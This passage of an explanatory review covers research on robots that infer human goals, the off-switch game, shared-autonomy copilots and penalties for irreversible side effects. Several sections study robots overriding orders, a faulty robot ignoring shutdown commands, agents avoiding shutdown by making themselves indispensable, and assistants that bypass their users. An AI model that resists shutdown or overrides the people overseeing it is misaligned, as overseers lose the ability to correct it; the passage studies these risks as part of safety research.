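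People who often give bad orders eventually gain the most from a robot that infers their goal, but the robot takes longer to learn it. Suppose the same one of two programs is always right, and running the wrong one loses 1 point. If the person orders the right program 90 per cent of the time, a robot that knows which program is right gains only 0.1 points per order over one that obeys. If the person orders it 60 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.4 points. But at 90 per cent, the program ordered most often in the first three orders is the right one 97 per cent of the time, while at 60 per cent it takes about 65 orders to reach 95 per cent. Milli and colleagues' simulations showed the same pattern.

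### One missing feature

Suppose the retired man from the earlier examples has a cleaning robot with three programs. One day in four, his granddaughter naps in the next room, and the thorough program would wake her.

| Program | Dust removed | Value on an ordinary day | Value on a nap day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Normal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Thorough | 3 | 3 | −2 |

The man never makes a mistake. He orders the thorough program on ordinary days and the normal one on nap days, so an obedient robot gets him an average of 2.75 a day.

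A robot that infers his preferences but accounts for dust and not noise sees him order the thorough program three times out of four. It concludes that he likes clean floors and sometimes orders the wrong program by mistake, so it runs the thorough program every day. Doing so is worth 1.75 on average, which makes the autonomy advantage −1. Observing more orders wouldn't change this, because the proportions would stay the same.

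Obedience would be better even if the man were quite unreliable. Completely random orders would be worth 1.58 a day, so the robot that ignores noise does better only if more than six in seven of his orders are random.

Irrelevant features do much less harm than missing ones. If the robot also recorded the colour of the light each program shows, it might at first infer that the man likes green, but the weight on colour would shrink towards zero as he gave more orders. In the simulations, where the person cared about ten features, robots with extra features still reached the largest possible advantage. They were also more obedient than a robot with the right features, because more features mean more ways to make sense of an order. Robots that lacked features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on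 the side of too many features.

Those simulated people were noisily rational, as the robot assumed, so the results are weak evidence about people with systematic biases. Each order also named one exact action, whereas an order such as "tidy up" has to be interpreted before anyone can obey it.

### Getting the person's error rate wrong

The robots in these simulations used a maximum-likelihood estimate, choosing the weights that made the person's orders most probable. The optimal robot in the theory is Bayesian, so it also starts with a prior, a belief about which weights are likely before it hears any orders.

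A maximum-likelihood robot does the same thing even if it is wrong about how noisy the person is, because the error only rescales the weights it infers and doesn't change how it ranks the programs.

The Bayesian robot doesn't have this protection, because how much an order counts against its prior depends on how often it assumes people give mistaken orders. Suppose it starts out fairly sure that people like thorough cleaning, and the man orders the light program three days in a row. It may keep running the thorough program if it assumes mistakes are frequent, but it will switch if it assumes he makes almost none.

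Milli and colleagues also prove that if any robot that infers goals this way would follow a person's first order, the maximum-likelihood robot would too. So the maximum-likelihood estimate, though worse in theory, is more obedient at the start and less sensitive to a wrong noise level. But it does not protect against missing features, since the robots that did worse than blind obedience used this estimate.

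### Checking whether any goal fits

A robot can look for signs that it lacks a feature before it starts overriding orders. Milli and colleagues' robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if it had inferred its weights from that order alone. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always pass this check, because when it has seen only one order, it follows that order whenever some set of weights makes it the best choice. If the robot fails too often, its features are probably incomplete, so it keeps obeying permanently.

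In the cleaning example, the order for the normal program shows that a feature is missing, because no weight on dust makes that program the single best choice. If the man likes removing dust, the thorough program is best, and if he dislikes it, the light one is. If the robot tolerates failures on up to 5 per cent of orders, one nap in the first ten days is enough to keep it obedient. There is a 6 per cent chance that the granddaughter doesn't nap in that time, in which case the robot starts waking her up.

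In the simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and equally well when none were. But the check considers each order separately, so it can miss contradictions between them. If the cleaning robot had only the light and thorough programs, the man would order the light one on nap days. That order alone fits a man who dislikes clean floors, so the robot would pass the check.

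The check also gets worse at detecting a missing feature as the robot's model includes more features, though extra features are fairly harmless in themselves. With ten actions and nine features that vary at random, every action is the best one for some set of weights, so a robot that lacked only the tenth feature would pass the check every time.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that passes for a different reason. A programming error makes it treat a good action and a bad one as the same action, and whenever it decides to take that action, it takes the bad one. During the trial period, the person keeps ordering the good action, and the robot finds that it predicts these orders perfectly. When it then begins to act on its own, it takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot now ignores every order to do so.

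### Learning less from corrections that make no sense

A check can also use all the evidence together. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot jointly estimate the weights and how random the person seems. If some set of weights explains the person's movements well, the person looks precise. If none does, the person looks random, which suggests that they care about something the robot doesn't know. Bobu and colleagues call the estimated precision situational confidence.

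Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot inferred their goals by weighting three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from a laptop. When the participants tried to protect the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the right weights. When they tried to keep the coffee away from their own bodies, which wasn't one of the features, the robot's confidence was low for every set of weights.

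From a different starting position, however, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. Given one of these paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse when a robot can represent more goals, because one of those goals will usually fit any single demonstration. More varied demonstrations would help.

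People can also correct a robot by pushing its arm while it moves. The full calculation is too slow for this, so Bobu and colleagues used a shortcut. The robot measures how a push changed each known feature, then calculates the smallest push that would have had the same effect. Someone who wants the cup lower will push straight down. If the push goes mostly sideways and lowers the cup only a little, a much gentler push straight down would have lowered it as much, so the person probably wanted something else. The robot learns less from less efficient pushes.

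Another twelve people tested this by correcting either the cup's height or its tilt. When the robot had the relevant feature, the new method did about as well as the standard one, which learns from every push. When the feature was missing, the new method got significantly closer to the right behaviour. In one example, a robot using the standard method treated attempts to keep the cup upright as corrections to its height, and its path began to wobble. The participants noticed less unwanted learning with the new method. They didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, which makes sense, because it only ignored the corrections it couldn't explain.

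The two checks lead to nearly opposite behaviour. When Milli and colleagues' robot finds that its model doesn't fit, it obeys. Bobu and colleagues' arm gives way while someone is pushing it, but then disregards the push and returns to its own plan. On a nap day, the first robot would run the normal program and the second would go back to the thorough one. For robots that share a task with a person, Bobu and colleagues suggest stopping to ask, which seems better than either behaviour when there is time.

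The right reaction depends on why the model doesn't fit. If the robot's model lacks a feature that matters to the person, the person knows something the robot doesn't, and the robot should obey. But obeying may be wrong if the person is behaving erratically. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a wrong set of goals from a wrong model of human behaviour.

### The off-switch game

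An order to shut down matters most when the robot is wrong about the person's goal, which is also when it may see least reason to obey. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* whether a robot that wants only what is good for a person would leave its off switch alone. The robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U, which the person knows and the robot doesn't, and being off is worth 0.

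Suppose the robot is considering clearing out the man's shed. It believes there is an 80 per cent chance he would like this, worth 1, and a 20 per cent chance he would hate it, worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the robot waits and the man always decides correctly, he allows the clear-out if he would like it and stops it if he would hate it, so waiting is worth 0.8. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone that comes entirely from its goal of helping him.

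Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes, waiting for a rational person's decision is never worse than acting or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This depends on the person's decision being informative about U. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting for it could never be better than choosing between acting and switching off.

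People make mistakes, though. If the man decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 1.2q − 0.4, which is more than 0.4 only if q is above two thirds. A robot that is 99 per cent sure he wants the shed cleared waits only if q is above 98 per cent. A completely certain robot has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms, for several models of human error, that a robot dealing with a person who isn't fully rational will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

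Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any belief and any pattern of mistakes. In their version, waiting is better than acting when the harm the person would prevent is greater than the benefit they would block by mistake:

P(bad) × P(stopped if bad) × average harm > P(good) × P(stopped if good) × average benefit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had derived a formula for a special case, in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the next best choice is then

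σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply this probability rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person responds more sharply to the action's value. It has less reason to wait when it strongly expects the action to be good or bad. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because the car is almost certain of its task and the child is a poor judge of driving.

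A designer could try to make a robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, because it gets worse at picking an action to propose. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When the robot has a reason not to wait

The game has only one round, and asking does not lower the payoff. The 2022 essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows why both assumptions matter. If there are later rounds, a robot that gets switched off loses the chance to learn more and help again. If asking lowers the payoff, the robot may do better without consulting even a perfectly rational person. In the shed example, a robot that is 80 per cent sure should ask if the interruption lowers the payoff by less than 0.4, but one that is 99 per cent sure should ask only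 if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.02.

The person also has to know as much as the robot does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant with code that will delete unwanted files. The code is written for either the old or the new version of the operating system. Only the person knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

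| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on the new system and stop it on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 1.75. So a perfectly rational person with a perfectly loyal assistant is better off if the assistant sometimes bypasses them. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, makes the best assistant defer less.

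The most important assumption here is that the true value of each action is among those the robot considers possible. Carey analyses a game in which a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. There is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. This robot is uncertain about what the person wants, as the theory recommends, but it believes the risky action is better either way, so it takes that action even when the person orders it to shut down. The robot therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average value of the game is negative however well the person plays.

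If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it disobeys. The average is then 0.9. This hard-coded rule is a structural proxy that covers only the shutdown order, and the robot still infers what people want in everything else. Carey argues for putting the rule in a small module that designers can verify separately, so that it works even if the rest of the program is wrong.

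A faulty robot may still avoid situations in which the module works, since being shut down scores badly by its own estimate. A large reward for shutting down doesn't solve this, because the robot then shuts itself down even when nothing is wrong. *Human Control* (2023) points out that an agent that obeys every shutdown order can still avoid being switched off by making itself indispensable. If only the cleaning robot could find the man's medicines, he would hesitate to switch it off.

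Some orders are wrong even though the person means exactly what they say. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot that refuses to bring beer to an alcoholic and an assistant asked to send phishing emails. An assistant that correctly inferred the sender's goal would write better phishing emails, because the sender's reward function doesn't include the recipients. The paper also argues that users should be able to override a refusal. That is defensible for the beer, where the person giving the order bears most of the risk, but it would make refusing to send the emails pointless.

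## What happens when people share control with a robot?

In shared autonomy, a person and an automatic assistant, often called a copilot, control one machine together. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, for example, the software adjusts many times a second how closely the arm follows their input. This could matter a great deal to people who can't steer well by hand. The review *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) points out that the signals people with motor impairments can give a machine are noisy, tiring to produce and low in information. Steering a many-jointed arm without assistance is therefore often slow and impractical. Even a good joystick is awkward. In the feeding study from *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, the arm could move in six ways but the joystick controlled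 only two at a time, so users had to keep switching modes.

Some copilots predict the person's target and steer towards it. If a robot arm is heading for a cup rather than a flask, the copilot turns the gripper to fit the cup's handle. Other copilots make the machine easier to control whatever the target is, for example by keeping a drone level while the pilot decides where to go. They don't need to predict the target, but they leave more of the work to the person.

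### The lunar-lander study

In 2020, Du and colleagues tested the second design on 20 people playing the lunar-lander game. Participants controlled a main engine and two side thrusters. Both copilots received a reward for landing between the flags, and neither inferred the goal explicitly. The only difference was that one also received the variance bonus.

After 25 practice rounds, each participant played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied the order so that practice wouldn't favour either copilot. Participants landed successfully in 33 per cent of rounds with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 such studies.

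The copilot with the bonus slowed and steadied the lander, although nobody had programmed it to. This makes sense, because a slow, upright craft can still reach many places, while a tumbling one will hit the ground nearby whatever the player does. But when the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A landed craft can't go anywhere else, so a copilot rewarded mainly for keeping places reachable has a reason to stay in the air. Du and colleagues tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and successful landings were most frequent at 0.001. Because they chose the weight by counting successful landings, even tuning the bonus relied on knowing what players wanted.

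Participants also rated both copilots on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | With bonus | Without bonus | p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I had enough control | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful inputs | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot improved my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |

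The correction accounts for a seven-question survey having seven chances to produce a difference by luck. After the correction, only the difference in ease is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The participants may have felt more in control with the bonus, but the study doesn't establish that they did. Some comments even suggest that players gained stability but lost some control of the side thrusters.

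The copilot without the bonus was also a weak baseline. In simulation, a pilot who pressed the wrong button 30 per cent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 per cent of rounds when flying alone, 8.5 per cent with this copilot and 30.7 per cent with the one that had the bonus. With a pilot who reacted slowly, the two copilots did about equally well, at 38.4 and 37.3 per cent. The bonus may therefore have helped mostly by giving the copilot something easier to learn from than rare successful landings. That would still be useful, but these results are weak evidence of how the bonus would compare with a copilot that inferred the landing site well.

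### Copilots without a list of goals

In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) had built the kind of copilot that study used as its baseline. It has no list of goals and no model of how people act. It receives the state of the craft and the player's current input, and learns by trial and error how much each action is worth. At the end of each round, it receives feedback on whether the craft landed in the right place.

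To leave the player in charge, the copilot discards actions that are much worse than the best one and takes whichever remaining action is closest to the player's input. It keeps an action a if

Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α)(Q_max − Q_min),

where Q is the estimated value of an action and α sets how much the copilot tolerates. In the study with people, α was 0.6. If the actions were worth between 0 and 10, the copilot would accept any input worth at least 4.

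All 12 players landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. Players and copilot together also found the landing site more often than the copilot did by itself, though they crashed more often than it did. Four other people flew a real drone, which had to land on a pad with its camera facing one of four objects. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had in mind. Pilots rarely reached the pad alone but consistently reached it with the copilot's help. Reddy and colleagues call the drone evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was small.

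A copilot without a list of goals can still depend on assumptions about the person. In one simulation, a pilot used only the side thrusters to point towards the landing site. A copilot trained with this pilot landed successfully in 46 per cent of rounds, but one trained with the slow pilot never did. The second copilot had learned what the slow pilot's inputs meant, and the same inputs meant something else when a different pilot gave them, which is an example of distribution shift between people.

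Reddy and colleagues also gave a copilot a list of landing sites and a model of the slow pilot. It used these to infer the goal, and did better than a copilot that worked from the raw inputs. They conclude that designers should use goal inference when they have an approximately correct model of the user. This agrees with the theory. Their method is for cases where no such model exists.

In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020), Schaff and Walter tested a copilot that makes the smallest change to the person's input that satisfies constraints unrelated to the goal. They used the same general reward for two games, one in which the pilot lands at a site and one in which the pilot flies to a point in the air. Human pilots did significantly better with this copilot than alone, though it had no information about their goal, even implicitly. This is cleaner evidence for goal-free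 help than the lunar-lander study, because the copilot got no reward for landing in the right place. However, the study compared the copilot with no help, not with goal inference.

### Correcting inputs towards expert behaviour

A copilot can also learn from examples of good control. *To the Noise and Back* (Yoneda, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained one on recordings of an expert program's flights, with the landing sites removed. The copilot adds random noise to the player's input and then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. Because the model has learned what expert actions look like, the resulting action is similar to the player's but closer to what an expert might do.

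A little noise added to the pilot's input preserves the pilot's intention, but more noise gives the copilot more control. At the maximum, none of the input remains, so the copilot flies well but picks a destination regardless of where the pilot wants to go. In a test where the pilot always wanted the goal on the left, a copilot on the highest setting went left and right equally often.

Seventeen people landed in 1.76 per cent of rounds without the copilot and 32.35 per cent with it. When the goal was to reach a point in the air instead, their success rate rose from 17.06 to 34.71 per cent. With the copilot's help, a simulated pilot that did nothing landed at the right site in 27 per cent of rounds, so the copilot may have made many of the landings with little information from the player.

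Yoneda and colleagues tested their copilot with 14 people who used a physical arm to place a ring on one of two posts while watching a video feed. The copilot raised their success rate from 89 to 100 per cent and cut the average time from 209 to 144 steps. Inferring the goal would have been easy with only two posts, but the test compared the copilot only with no assistance.

Their method corrects every input by the same amount, whether or not it needs correcting. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, changed this. Their copilot replaces the player's action only when its own action is better for every possible goal. For each goal g, it compares the value of its own action c with that of the player's action p, and computes

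A = average over g of sign[Q(c | g) − Q(p | g)].

The sign is 1 when the copilot's action is better and −1 when it is worse, so A reaches 1 only when the copilot's action is better for every goal. Suppose there are nine landing sites and the craft is tipping over. Levelling it helps with all nine, so the copilot steps in. If the craft is drifting left instead, moving it right would help with some sites and hurt with others, so the copilot does nothing.

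Eight people played the game alone, with the diffusion copilot always on, and with the same copilot under this rule.

| | Alone | Always on | Only when every goal agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the goal | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Crashed | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |

The always-on copilot prevented more crashes, but it often kept the craft in the air or landed it in the wrong place. Both failures nearly disappeared when the copilot stopped interfering with choices that depended on the goal.

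The rule uses a list of goals but never estimates which one the person has, much like Heitzig and Potham's objective. It still works fairly well when the list is wrong. In a simulated arm task, a pilot who often moved at random hit 1.6 targets a minute alone and 3.3 with the copilot. When the researchers replaced the real goals with positions the arm might reach next, the rate was 2.9. When the copilot had learned the value of actions from only five fixed targets, the rate was 2.4. The copilot that was always on hit no targets, perhaps because it couldn't work out their exact position from the pilot's movements.

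The drawback is that the copilot withholds help that would be good for the person's actual goal but bad for another possible goal. A slow pilot in the same arm task improved only from 8.5 to 8.7 targets a minute. McMahan and colleagues similarly argue that empowerment usually does worse than goal inference because it doesn't directly help the person reach the goal, but they didn't test an empowerment-based copilot.

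### Learning what a person's signals mean

All these copilots rely on the person's input already having a sensible meaning, such as "left" when the joystick moves left. Eye movements or muscle signals used to control a machine may not have one at first. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) designed an interface that learns what the input means without requiring feedback or information about the person's task.

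The interface tries out different ways of turning commands into actions and gives each one the score

I(x; s) + I(x; s′ | s) = I(x; (s, s′)),

where x is the person's command, s is the current state and s′ is the next one. The second term on the left is the person's control over what happens next. Like the lift with its buttons wired the wrong way round, a keyboard with scrambled keys scores as well on this term as a normal one. The first term is meant to solve that problem. It measures how much the situation reveals about the command, on the assumption that people respond to the same situation more consistently when an interface makes sense to them. Someone typing on a scrambled keyboard would hit more wrong keys.

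Twelve people moved a cursor to a target with a mouse whose directions the program had rotated. They used five random rotations and, in a separate phase, rotations the program chose to increase its score. Within 30 minutes, the program usually settled on no rotation or one of 180 degrees, which people find easy to reverse in their heads. The cursor stayed much closer to the target with the program's chosen rotations than with random ones. Across people and rotations, the rank correlation between the score and actual performance was 0.87.

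A random rotation is an easy test, and an ordinary mouse would have passed it too. In a harder test, the only player, the paper's first author, used hand gestures to play the lunar-lander game, where no mapping from gestures to controls is obvious in advance. After 200 rounds, the player could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed.

### When the robot predicts the target

The evidence for predicting the target is at least as good. Besides the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues had ten people with robotics experience pick up a flask, a block and a cup with a robot arm. This second study compared two assistants, both of which predicted which object the person wanted from their joystick movements.

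One assistant helped only once it was confident about the person's goal. Its confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the hand's distance to the nearest object and D is a cutoff, so it gave no help until the hand came close to an object. The other assistant helped from the start. It chose movements by their average value across the three objects, weighted by how likely each object was to be the goal. If all three were in front of the hand, it moved the hand forwards before the person's goal was clear. Like CLIPS in the gem game, both assistants ignored the robot's own movements when updating their predictions.

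People finished faster (p = 0.006) and moved the joystick less (p = 0.021) with the assistant that helped from the start than with the more patient one. They also felt less in control (p = 0.007), and one participant disliked the feeling that the faster assistant "has a mind of its own". When people rated how much they would like to use each system, the faster assistant averaged 4.1 out of 7 and the more patient one 4.9, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

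In the feeding study of 23 people, help from the start led to significantly more successful trials than the joystick alone or the assistant that waited. The robot's camera had found all three bites of food, so the list of goals was complete. These conditions favor goal inference, but they are also realistic for an arm that feeds someone from a plate.

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2016), Liu, Hamrick and colleagues studied 196 people working online with virtual robots. The person and the robot shared a task but not control of a single machine, since each moved their own figure. They had to visit five or six points on a screen as quickly as possible, including some that they had to visit together. One robot kept its original plan unless it became impossible, another made a new plan whenever the person reached a point, and a third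 predicted the person's next point while the person was still moving.

The predicting robot was wrong about the next point 27 per cent of the time. It still cut the average completion time by 0.47 seconds compared with the robot that waited for the person to arrive, and participants rated it 0.91 points higher on a seven-point scale. A robot that was given the next point saved 0.69 seconds and was rated 1.44 points higher than the waiting robot. The wrong predictions did little harm because the robot kept updating them and could turn round. A mistake would have done more harm if the robot had pushed a heavy block onto someone's goal.

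Liu and colleagues didn't test a robot that tried to increase the person's options, and their participants couldn't control the path their figure took. Their study is good evidence that prediction helps people divide up a known list of tasks, but it doesn't show how people feel when software alters their movements.

### Where speed and felt control pull apart

Assistance made people faster but less in control in both the grasping study and the robot-arm study by Collier and colleagues. In the lunar-lander game, better performance came with equal or higher ratings of control. McMahan and colleagues found that players rated the selective copilot significantly higher than the always-on one for ease, control and how much their inputs mattered. Players rated their inputs as mattering about as much with the selective copilot as when flying alone, even though they landed more than six times as often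 with it.

Reddy and colleagues found a possible explanation in 2022, when they reanalyzed recordings from the 2018 lunar-lander study. They measured how much a player's command revealed about the craft's next state, and this measure tended to be lowest in the rounds where players did best. The copilot had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the players' commands, which reduced their control over the next moment. But players whose craft stayed in the air could still decide where it landed. When the researchers measured the commands' effect on the end of the round, up to 1,000 steps later, the correlation with performance became positive.

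A copilot can give people more control over the outcome even as it reduces their control over the movement. In the lander game, most people crashed without help, so they had little control over the outcome to begin with. In the grasping task, steering the arm directly was relatively easy and people could have reached the object anyway, so they mainly noticed the control they lost. No study has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also differed in their machines and their questions. If the explanation is right, an assistant that maximises a person's control needs to know whether that person cares more about the movement or the result. Reddy and colleagues call this the main limit on how widely their method applies.

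An assistant that knows which object a person wants can still move towards it in a way the person doesn't like. Some participants in the grasping study let the arm do most of the moving and only nudged it towards the right object, while others kept pushing against it. For one of those who pushed against it, Javdani and colleagues calculated what the assistant would have done if it had known the object with certainty. Its movements would still sometimes have opposed the person's, because its model of how this person liked to move was wrong.

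### Disabled users and physical robots

Most of these participants were young adults without motor impairments, and many were playing a video game. In the three lunar-lander studies from 2018, 2020 and 2023, the average age was 24 or 25. An assistant that feels intrusive to them might be welcome to someone who finds every joystick movement tiring, or even less welcome to someone who already depends on others for most things.

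Work from 2025 has begun to include disabled people, but mostly early in design. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) used an online survey to ask people with severe motor disabilities, their families and friends, and medical professionals which tasks they wanted a robot arm to do. But the people who then used the physical system had no motor impairments. *Giving Sense to Inputs* (2025) reports an exploratory study with wheelchair users, who were strongly engaged. Participants in its trials seemed relaxed because the robot moved by itself and they had to step in only when necessary. The paper calls for more rigorous evaluation.

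The assistants in the grasping study assumed a fixed goal, but users may change their minds. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), 12 people steered a physical robot towards items of stationery on a desk. Depending on the trial, they kept to one item, switched when they heard a sound, or wavered between items. The study compares ordinary assistance with assistance in which the robot also communicates with the operator through its behaviour. It doesn't test assistance based on the person's options instead of their goal.

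Sometimes the person can indicate the target directly. The eye-tracking system lets users choose an object by looking at it, and the robot then carries out the movements. For someone who can move their eyes but not their arms, selecting a cup once may be much less work than steering towards it while software infers the target, and it leaves the choice of cup to them.

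## Does avoiding irreversible changes protect unstated wishes?

Someone who selects a cup by looking at it has told the robot arm what to fetch, but hasn't told it to avoid knocking over the glass beside it. Even a clear order omits most of what a person cares about, because nobody can list everything a robot shouldn't do. A side effect is an unnecessary change that a robot makes while doing its task. Computer-use agents cause side effects too, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that the people who write scoring rules for such tasks often can't foresee these mistakes.

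A penalty on irreversible changes might protect some unstated wishes. If a robot puts a vase on the wrong shelf, the owner can complain and put it back, but if the robot breaks the vase, it is too late to complain. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which designers watch the robot, notice what they left out and correct the reward. The correction helps only if the robot hasn't already destroyed what they forgot to mention.

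### The penalty for breaking a vase

In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty called relative reachability. It compares the states a robot can still reach with those it could have reached from a baseline, such as the world in which it did nothing. At each step the robot receives its task reward minus β times the penalty, which is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x. R(s; x) is the reachability of x from s, which is the expected value of γᴺ on the best route, where N is the number of steps. If γ is 1, this is the probability of ever reaching x. If γ is lower, states that take longer to reach count for less. The robot loses reward for making states less reachable than they are from the baseline, but gains none for making them more reachable.

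Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room, and a vase can be intact or broken, which makes four possible states. If the robot does nothing, all four stay reachable. Once it breaks the vase, it can reach only the two states where the vase is broken. With γ at 1, the reachability of the other two drops from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Walking around the vase keeps all four states reachable, so there is no penalty.

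If walking around the vase takes two extra steps, each with a reward of −1, and the penalty for breaking it applies once, the robot will avoid breaking the vase when 0.5β is more than 2, or β is above 4. If making an omelette has a reward of 50 and breaking the egg also carries a penalty of 0.5β, the robot will still make the omelette as long as β is below 100.

An older penalty checks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, so every irreversible act brings the maximum penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this penalty and relative reachability in a grid where a box blocks the way to a goal. The robot can push the box sideways, where it can move the box again later, or into a corner, where the box is stuck. Either way, the robot ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the starting position. With the older penalty, the robot took the shortest route and pushed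 the box into the corner. With relative reachability, it pushed the box sideways because that left more states reachable.

Relative reachability penalizes each additional broken vase, but by less each time. In a room with many vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, breaking the second removes a further quarter, and breaking the tenth removes about a thousandth. The penalty therefore gives a robot that has broken nine vases almost no reason to spare the tenth, although the owner may now care about it more than before. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give each state a weight learned from human feedback. That would help, but it would also make the penalty partly a learned model of the person's goal.

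### The choice of baseline

If the baseline is the world as the robot found it, the robot has a reason to stop changes it should leave alone. In one of the grid tests, a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry diner. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot with this baseline took it off the belt.

If the baseline is the world in which the robot never acted, the robot leaves the sushi alone but may undo its own good work. In another test, it earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The vase would have broken without the robot, so rescuing it departed from the baseline. With several versions of the penalty, the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

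Turner and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the robot has already done. With this stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized at most once for rescuing the vase and has no reason to reverse the rescue. To catch delayed effects, the robot also predicts what would follow if it did nothing from then on. Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of this baseline, and relative reachability did well with it in the sushi, vase and box tests.

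In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) found a problem with this approach. In their example, a robot has to leave the house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the robot does nothing, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. The researchers therefore recommend comparing with a world in which the robot has done nothing from the start, where the vase is intact. But this is the same baseline that led the robot to put the rescued vase back on the belt.

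Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. A self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so if it is judged against that outcome, it could spill coffee over the seats without a penalty. Recent papers still differ on which baseline to use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline, while *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm relative to a reference action that the designer can specify. For a patient with an early-stage disease, the reference action could be a less invasive treatment than surgery. Choosing it well requires already knowing something about what the patient would want.

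### Keeping random goals within reach

The method in *Conservative Agency*, called attainable utility preservation, uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the robot some auxiliary goals, which needn't have anything to do with its task or with what the person wants. The penalty for an action a in state s is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the robot could still collect on auxiliary goal i after that action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot scales this sum and subtracts it from its task reward.

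Preserving a robot's ability to pursue even random goals can protect unstated wishes, because many goals depend on the same things. Spilling paint on a factory floor interferes with everything that needs a clean floor, probably including whatever the designers forgot to mention. In a small grid, five random goals were enough to keep the robot from pushing a crate into a corner.

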